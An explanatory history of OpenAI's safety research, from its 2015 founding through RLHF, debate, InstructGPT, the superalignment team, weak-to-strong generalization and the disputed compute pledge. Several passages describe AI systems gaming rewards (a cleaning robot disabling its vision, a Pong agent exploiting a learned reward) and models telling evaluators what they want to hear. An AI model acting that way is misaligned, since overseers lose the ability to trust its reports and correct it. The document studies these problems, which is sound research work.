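# The OpenAI Safety Fellowship and the history of OpenAI's safety research

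## OpenAI's safety research from 2015 to mid-2023

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is a pilot program in which OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, pays outside researchers to study the safety of advanced AI systems from September 2026 to February 2027. Applications opened on 6 April 2026, and the program offers fellows a stipend, mentors and computing support, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems (OpenAI, 2026). By then OpenAI had closed several of its own safety teams, which affects how people judge the program. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, The New Yorker had reported on two of those closures hours before the announcement. Whether a fellowship could replace research inside the company depends on what that research involved and what it needed.

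*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers and users intend. *Safety research* includes alignment, testing models for dangerous abilities, making them robust (reliable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions) and preventing misuse. *Compute* is the processing capacity needed to train, run and study AI models. *API credits* are prepaid use of a company's models through its API, the public programming interface that connects customers' software to the models. *Internal access* means access to the company's own systems, such as unreleased models, training runs and internal records. A researcher with API credits can query a released model and study its replies, while one with internal access can also examine a model before release, watch its training and change the training itself.

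### The founding, the charter and the Anthropic split

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit that would advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs, and Ilya Sutskever was its research director. Donors committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the first few years. They encouraged researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. The founders warned that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly", but offered no research program to prevent such damage.

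The wording of that post has since changed. Conn (2015) reproduced it the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In her copy, AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The sentence on OpenAI's own page now ends at "possible". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the company also removed "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit. The word was not binding, though, and the 2018 charter is the better text to hold the company to.

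OpenAI's charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stretch before AGI would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The specifics would be settled in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. The promise is loose because the charter names no outside judge of which projects count as value-aligned or when their chance of success has passed one half. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

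OpenAI still cited the clause in February 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Altman (2026) left it out of a new list of five principles in *Our principles*. He wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the promise to step aside. That may be right in spirit, but the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 and still included the clause.

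At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors, saying they wanted to put safety first. According to *What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, Amodei had run the safety team and also led the effort to scale up GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. He argued for scaling partly on the grounds that better safety research required more capable models, although outsiders tend to see the two roles as opposed.

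Less safety research left with him than people often assume, if Jacob Hilton's count is right. Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, wrote *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* in August 2022. Chris Olah, who had led the company's work on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network), became a cofounder of Anthropic, and most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped. But the main alignment group, the Reflection team, carried on as the Alignment team. Of its seven members at the time of the split, four were still at OpenAI in August 2022 and none worked at Anthropic.

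Altman had reviewed a draft of the post, and Hilton cautioned that the split was more complicated than he could explain. In March 2026 he added that many of the post's claims no longer held and that OpenAI's leaders had a strong tendency to mislead. But readers can easily check the seven names, which appear on a published paper.

### Five concrete problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) shaped OpenAI's early safety work by setting out five problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once. John Schulman was the only one of its six authors who worked at OpenAI. Three were at Google Brain, including Amodei and Olah, and Paul Christiano was at Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and Christiano all later joined OpenAI.

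"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that talk of superintelligence had made the subject needlessly speculative. It focused instead on accidents, in which a designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the finished system does something harmful that the designer did not expect. Its running example was an office-cleaning robot.

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because the direct route is faster.
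- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones, but nobody has time to check each decision.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try out mopping strategies without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that work in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

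Much of the paper explains why the easy fixes fail. If the designer penalizes every difference between the room now and the room at the start, the robot also has a reason to undo changes that other people make. If the designer rewards bleach use because it goes along with good cleaning, the robot can earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

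*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the original list of problems as a commonly cited taxonomy and examines three of them in real-world cases to find what the original definitions leave out. Scalable oversight became the main focus of safety research at OpenAI. Human judgment is the best available signal of what people want, but it is slow and expensive to collect, so the obvious approach was to get as much use as possible from a small amount of it.

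### Learning a reward from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Somebody has to write the reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and the AI company DeepMind, had people choose between examples of behavior and trained a second neural network to work out the reward from their choices. Three processes ran side by side:

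1. The agent acted in a simulated world, and a standard algorithm adjusted it to earn more of the *predicted* reward.
2. The software cut pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the agent's behavior. A person marked one clip as better, called a tie, or declined to compare them.
3. The second network, the reward predictor, adjusted its estimates to fit all the choices so far.

The link between rewards and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write R(A) for the total reward that the predictor assigns to clip A, and R(B) for the total it assigns to clip B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

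P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If R(A) is 2 and R(B) is 1, then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals, so totals of 12 and 11 also give 0.73. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win in the same way.

Training adjusts the predictor to reduce a penalty for poor forecasts, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the clip the person chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, so picking B shifts the predictor's estimates toward B by more than picking A would shift them toward A.

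People also misclick, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random, which turns a probability of 0.73 into 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71. The correction hardly matters for a close pair but matters a lot for a lopsided one. With a gap of 10, the plain formula gives the "wrong" choice a chance of about 1 in 22,000, so one careless answer would change the predictor a lot. The correction raises that chance to about 5%.

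The contractors who made the comparisons read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds per pair. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons typically did almost as well as agents trained on 700 error-free comparisons computed from the true reward, which nearly matched agents trained on the true reward itself. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 human comparisons each. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level. In the racing game Enduro, it outperformed a standard algorithm trained on the real score, apparently because people gave credit for any progress toward passing another car. Each human result comes from a single run, while the results from computed comparisons average three or five runs, so small differences between them mean little.

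The result people remember is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips repeatedly, landing upright. Nobody had a reward function for backflips, but the robot learned them in under an hour from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves.

A less famous result is more relevant to safety. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, the predictor captured only part of the true goal, and the agent exploited what it missed. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced endless identical rallies. This is reward hacking with a learned reward rather than a hand-written one, and the remedy was to keep collecting human comparisons as the agent changed.

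Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in compute and $36 in labor at the US minimum wage, so a university group or a fellow with a modest budget could have done the experiment.

The method became reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and by 2022 it was OpenAI's main technique for aligning the language models it sold. Researchers have since simplified it. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes variants including Direct Preference Optimization, from 2023, which keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but removes the separate reward predictor.

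### Debate

Comparisons work only when the person can tell which clip is better. People can easily recognize a backflip but struggle to spot an error deep in a long proof. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed using a second AI system to find the errors. Two agents play a zero-sum game in which each sees a question and states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks as the winner the one that gave the most true and useful information.

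The debate method depends on a claim that "AI safety via debate" calls central: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In the paper's example, two debaters are asked where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob counters that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks the weakest point it can find in the other's case, and the exchange follows a single line of argument until it reaches something the judge can settle. The judge never sees a full list of the pros and cons of both places.

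Irving and colleagues supported this with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who can only check a proposed solution can handle problems in the class NP. If the same judge instead watches a debate between perfect players, and the number of rounds grows in step with the size of the question, the judge can handle problems in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is far larger.

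For example, suppose Alice claims an exact number of primes below some hundred-digit number. Nobody could count them, but the rules can require her to say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those two counts must be false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After roughly 330 halvings, they are arguing over whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. The paper describes this as only an analogy, since real agents are not perfect players and human judges are not algorithms.

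The one formal experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. In the debate version, two players saw the whole image, committed themselves to different digits and took turns revealing six pixels to the judge. One player was always honest. The other tried all nine false digits on each image and won if any of them fooled the judge. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the judge alone was right 48.2% of the time and the honest player won 85.2% of the time. Without the advance commitment, the liar could change its answer midway, and the honest player's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

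The experiment showed a real effect, but under very favorable conditions. A search algorithm played both sides, no people or language were involved, and neither player could lie about a pixel. OpenAI also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. In informal trials there, lying was extremely difficult. "AI safety via debate" also lists reasons for concern. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and some disputes may never come down to a step that a layperson can follow.

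Research on debate continues, much of it now outside OpenAI, but unlike RLHF, the method has not become a standard way to train commercial models. Irving co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), about how a developer might use debate in arguing that a system is safe, and a theory paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). The Australian AI Safety Institute collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). The earlier concern about human judges also seems to persist, going by the title of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026).

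### InstructGPT

GPT-3 learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which differs from doing what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the 2017 method to this problem. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and some from OpenAI's customers.
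2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The team fitted a reward model to these with the Bradley–Terry formula, now applied to written answers where the earlier study had video clips.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model from the first step to score well with the reward model, on 31,000 further prompts. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting point kept it from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

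The contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of a GPT-3 of equal size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the preferences of the people who trained it.

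InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but no fewer otherwise. It did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

The training made the model worse at some standard language tests, a loss that OpenAI called an "alignment tax". Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training recovered most of the loss. The final training of the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself.

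Ouyang and colleagues openly described whose preferences they had aligned the model to. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions. The prompts came from customers admitted from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, which biased the group toward the company's networks. The team prioritized helpfulness over harmlessness during training, and in most cases the model followed users' instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic output than GPT-3 did. It also accepted false premises, offering several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

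Unlike the backflip experiment, this one could not have been run in a university lab, even with API credits, because the team retrained GPT-3 itself. They used prompts that people had typed into OpenAI's own interface.

OpenAI used InstructGPT's techniques in ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and critics have argued ever since over whether the work counts as safety research. In *What just happened?*, the former colleague argues that the work differed little from what someone trying to raise capabilities would have done, and that ChatGPT then drew many billions of dollars into the AI race. Christiano has replied that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had used supervised training on good dialogues instead of RLHF.

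*What just happened?* argues against him by citing the 1.3-billion-parameter model's win over a larger model, but it wrongly assumes that the larger model, which was plain GPT-3, had already had supervised training. Ouyang and colleagues did find that reinforcement learning improved results beyond supervised training alone, so the criticism still has some force. The episode shows that a method for making models do what users want also makes them easier to sell.

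### The 2022 plan

Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 experiment at DeepMind, moved to OpenAI in 2021 and helped lead the Alignment team when it built InstructGPT. According to Hilton's post, OpenAI had roughly 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy in August 2022.

That same month Leike, Schulman and Jeffrey Wu published the team's strategy in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). They did not expect RLHF to be sufficient for AGI, because it depends on people being able to judge what a system has done, and people will not be able to find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper. A model might then learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear.

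The plan had three parts: train models with human feedback, train models to help people evaluate other models, and eventually train models to do alignment research themselves. Some work on the second part already existed. One model summarized books chapter by chapter so that a person could check a summary of the whole book. Another wrote criticisms of its own summaries, and people who read these criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. The criticisms also helped people find flaws in summaries that humans had deliberately made plausible but wrong. This method resembles debate, but with one critic and no opponent. The results are good evidence that assistance helps people find more errors, though counting errors doesn't measure whether people judged the summary correctly overall.

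For the third part, which was a gamble, Leike and his co-authors proposed to build a system just good enough to do alignment research faster and better than people can, and let it take over most of the work. They doubted that anyone would soon find an alignment solution that works for AI of any strength. They thought their proposal was feasible mainly because checking research is easier than producing it, so humans could review the system's work. They also argued that the system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, which should make it easier to align than a general one.

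OpenAI's 2022 post "Our Approach to Alignment Research" listed weaknesses in its own plan. It warned that an AI assistant's subtle biases could grow as other systems came to depend on it, and that the least capable model that could really help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to trust. The post also admitted that OpenAI was underinvesting in robustness and interpretability. OpenAI's interpretability work had mostly stopped when Olah left.

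That March, Leike had also conceded that a system close in design to his automated alignment researcher might speed up AI progress more than alignment. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes the passage. Day to day, alignment research and research that advances AI look much the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, long-standing critics of the AI companies' approach to alignment, also disagreed with the plan. But their co-worker Rob Bensinger wrote on their behalf that they strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it, and that they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too.

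In July 2023, OpenAI set a deadline for the plan and committed compute to it. Leike said in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that he and Sutskever would lead a new team with four years to solve the alignment of AI smarter than people, and that OpenAI was committing 20% of the compute it had secured so far.

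## The superalignment team, July 2023 to May 2024

Sutskever and Leike announced the team on 5 July 2023 in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the project his main research focus. Leike was head of alignment. Their goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". They defined *superintelligence* as AI much smarter than people and believed it could arrive within the decade. They focused on superintelligence rather than AGI because they didn't know how fast AI would advance and wanted to prepare for the harder case. Success would mean convincing other machine learning and safety researchers with evidence and arguments.

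The team still planned to build the automated alignment researcher described in the 2022 plan, then use a great deal of compute to scale up its work. To check this system, the team would automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of problems inside the network. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

Most of the earlier alignment team joined the superalignment team, according to posts by Leike reported in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI's work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models would continue separately.

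Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, praised "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower" in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*. But he was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan itself, because he couldn't see how it made the hard parts of the problem any easier.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". People often remember the pledge as a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, and the South China Morning Post described it that way in a July 2023 headline.

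The words "to date" limit the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. To use invented numbers, if OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by then, the pledge would cover 2,000 of them. If it had 100,000 chips two years later, those 2,000 would be only 2% of the total but would still fulfill the pledge.

The compute pledge was still large. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount". In an April 2026 investigation of Altman's record for The New Yorker, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz put the pledge's potential value at more than a billion dollars. Leike told them the initiative had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

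The words "over the next four years" are harder to pin down. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an article for Fortune, spoke to a person familiar with the team who said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the share. That person could think of at least three readings. With the same 10,000 chips, they work out like this:

- **20% in each of the four years.** The team has 2,000 chips throughout.
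- **5% in each of the four years.** The team has 500 chips throughout.
- **1% or 2% a year at first, and the rest in the fourth year.** The team has 100 or 200 chips for three years, then 1,700 or 1,400.

A researcher who expected 2,000 chips and received 100 would think OpenAI had broken its promise, but OpenAI could reply that most of the compute wasn't due yet.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

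The team's best-known experiment addressed a weakness in RLHF that Leike had already admitted, its reliance on people who can judge what a system has done. No superhuman general model existed to test, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested an analogy, with a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superintelligence. Leike and Sutskever were among the paper's 12 authors.

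For each task, the team went through three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label a fresh set of examples. This is the weak supervisor, and some of its labels are wrong.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. This score is the ceiling.

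The student could learn to reproduce its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better, because a large model has already learned a lot from its original training. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some ability to judge whether the code does what the user asked. The weak labels then only have to indicate the task, and the student can use what it has already learned to do it.

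Their measure of success was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 50%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60%, for a PGR of zero, and one that did worse than its supervisor would have a negative PGR. Because PGR is a fraction of the gap, it can look impressive even when the gap is tiny. With a gap of one point, a PGR of 50% would be a gain of only half a point.

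The models came from the same family as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, but had not been trained to act as assistants. The largest was trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, turned into two-way choices on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | A training term that rewards confidence |
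| Chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best next move | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors; up to 40% or more when the two models were closer in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modeling for ChatGPT, where the model predicts which answer a person will prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations |

The confidence term produced the most striking result. Ordinary training penalizes the student whenever it departs from a label. If the supervisor labels a sarcastic review positive and the student classifies it as negative, training pushes the student toward the wrong answer. The added term counteracts this by reinforcing the student's own prediction. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt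 the performance of smaller students, presumably because their own predictions were less reliable. The method also assumes that a model's confident answer is the one its supervisor would want on reflection. That assumption is reasonable for the sentiment of a review, but much less so for whether the model itself is safe.

In chess, the team had the smallest model teach a slightly larger one, which taught a still larger one, and so on up to the student. Alignment researchers had discussed this idea, called bootstrapping, for years. It helped in chess, where wide gaps between teacher and student had caused problems, but in early trials it helped little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modeling.

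The discouraging result was in reward modeling, because RLHF uses a reward model in place of human judgment. Further training on the conversations without the human preferences raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. Stopping the training at the best possible moment raised it to 30–40%, but Burns and colleagues called this cheating because they needed the correct answers to know when to stop. They concluded that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

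The stopping point mattered because students with much weaker supervisors tended to improve and then get worse, well before they had seen every training example once. They had begun to learn the supervisor's errors. Larger students copied those errors less than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues suggest that small models' mistakes may be hard for large models to imitate.

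That may not apply to human mistakes. A future model trained on human writing will be very good at predicting what a person would say, so it might easily copy a human supervisor's errors. The researchers gave this as the first of two main reasons for thinking their results too optimistic. The second was that GPT-4's training text already contained human answers to many questions like the ones in the tests. Superhuman knowledge will not be in the training text in the same way, and may be harder to draw out. They tested this second concern once, by using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise newer vision models that had been trained without labels. The newer models still did much better than AlexNet.

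Another weakness was that the team repeatedly compared its methods with the correct answers while developing them, although it held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later. It also trained a reward model but did not use it to train an assistant. The 2017 experiments had shown how an agent can exploit flaws in a learned reward, so a reward model that scores well on a fixed test might still fail once another model is trained to maximize its reward. Burns and colleagues described their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in real systems yet.

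The GPT-4 experiments and the work with private data used to train ChatGPT's reward models needed a team inside OpenAI. But the basic experiment works with any two models of different strength and requires no human labelers. OpenAI released code for it, and other researchers took it up. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived mathematical limits on how well the student can do and tested them on language models. It found that the main constraints are the quality of the supervisor and the training objective, and it warned against training too long on weak labels, which fits what Burns and colleagues had seen. OpenAI encouraged such outside work with a grant program, Superalignment Fast Grants, announced in the same month as Burns and colleagues' paper.

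### The November 2023 board crisis

A month before the paper came out, the team had lost the active support of Sutskever, one of its two leaders. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever voted for the dismissal, along with Helen Toner, an AI policy expert; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, a founder of the website Quora. The board's public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

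Safety was part of the dispute, but the main question was whether the board could believe what Altman told it about safety. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman and Sutskever had disagreed over how fast to commercialize AI and how to reduce the potential harm to the public. Fuller accounts came in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial. McCauley described Altman's resistance to oversight and the board's "real doubts" about trusting him, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Farrow and Marantz found a similar allegation in memos Sutskever had written for the board, and an OpenAI representative told them the matter was "not a big deal".

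Sutskever testified that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building safe AGI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). These recollections come from people who had tried to remove Altman, and they were given in a case brought by his rival Elon Musk. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. But the suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the board was right to distrust Altman.

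The crisis changed who oversaw safety work at OpenAI. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. Rosie Campbell worked on the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. She testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

The other was Sutskever's absence. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that within days he said he deeply regretted his part in the firing. He backed Altman's return but never went back to work at the company. According to some reports, he led the superalignment team remotely, but people familiar with its work told Kahn that he had no role in directing it after Thanksgiving, and that nobody else on the team had enough political weight at OpenAI to win arguments about compute.

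### The departures and the end of the team

The team broke up in the spring of 2024. In April OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a coauthor of the weak-to-strong paper, for allegedly leaking information, an accusation he disputes. On 14 May the company announced that Sutskever was leaving (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Leike announced his departure on 15 May in a post that read, in full, "I resigned".

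The two men gave different reasons for leaving. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that he had left because he "had a big new vision", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. He announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024. His departure therefore isn't straightforward evidence of a protest over safety, whatever he thought of Altman. But he testified at the 2026 trial that the team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

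Leike resigned in protest. In a series of posts on 17 May, he said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He wanted OpenAI to put more effort into security, safety and alignment. Farrow and Marantz quote an earlier email that he sent to board members after the release of GPT-4, in which he described OpenAI's priorities as product and revenue first, capabilities second, and alignment and safety third.

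The same day, OpenAI confirmed to WIRED that it had disbanded the team, as Quartz reported. The company reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups. John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who had helped write the 2022 plan, would lead research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024). OpenAI presented the change as integration and said it had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). In Kahn's account, the company told the staff about the closure only after Leike had quit. Both could be true if OpenAI had already started to move the team into its other research and the resignations completed the breakup.

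So the work could continue, although it no longer had its own leaders or a separate claim on compute. By August 2024 Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, who all co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, had also left, according to Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*.

Altman first replied to Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then posted a longer statement thanking Leike and saying that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving as its models raised the stakes. They called for rigorous testing, world-class security and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took the statement to mean that OpenAI would focus much more on testing the models it was building, and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. This strategy is defensible, because tests on real models can prove a theory wrong. But the superalignment team had also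 been running experiments on real models, and it was meant to prepare for models that people couldn't test properly.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the closure "very bad news" by OpenAI's own standards. The company's leaders had repeatedly warned that AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Did OpenAI keep the compute pledge?

Leike gave no figures when he complained about compute. William Saunders, another member of the team, told a US Senate hearing in September 2024 that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful", but he gave no figures either (Saunders, 2024). People who spoke anonymously to two publications gave more specific evidence.

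Within days of the closure, half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came from the ordinary budget, which the company revised each quarter. When the team asked for extra capacity between budgets, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

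His sources had reason to stay anonymous because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed the company to take back the vested equity of former employees who criticized it. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it.

They disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board crisis, which would fit with Sutskever's loss of influence. One said the team had been short of compute from the start.

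Two years later, Farrow and Marantz reported that the team had actually received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on it or closely with it. One researcher said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

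Farrow and Marantz write in The New Yorker that the team's researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, and add in parentheses that OpenAI "disputes this". They don't specify whether OpenAI also disputes the figure of 1% to 2%, and they report no competing figure from the company.

That figure is also hard to compare with the pledge because the four people were describing a share of the company's compute, apparently as it stood while the team existed, whereas the pledge was a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had tripled the imaginary 10,000 chips to 30,000 while the team was at work, 1% to 2% of the new total would be 300 to 600 chips, or 3% to 6% of the original amount. That would be roughly on schedule if the promise meant 5% a year, but far behind if it meant 20% every year. OpenAI's compute would have had to grow at least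 tenfold in ten months for 1% to 2% of it to equal 20% of the original amount.

On the numbers alone, OpenAI's best defense is therefore that it planned to provide more of the compute later, but the rest of the evidence counts against this. Murati reportedly told Leike that the commitment was unrealistic, which would be an odd answer if the compute were still coming. OpenAI also closed the team in its first year, so the team could not receive any larger share planned for later.

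The company has since argued instead that the pledge never belonged to one team. In a July 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute it was actually devoting to safety. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was upholding its promise, as NDTV reported. He described the pledge as at least 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured, over several years, and wrote that it "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company".

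The original announcement partly supports Kwon. Sutskever and Leike had called the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" and said they expected "many teams to contribute". But they had promised the compute for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and had described making ChatGPT safe and preventing misuse as separate work. Under Kwon's wording, that work could also count toward the compute commitment.

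Altman loosened the terms further the next day. In a post that Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduced, he wrote that OpenAI had committed "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". He left out "secured to date", so, read literally, he was promising a fifth of all OpenAI's computing resources, a much larger amount than in 2023, for a much wider range of work.

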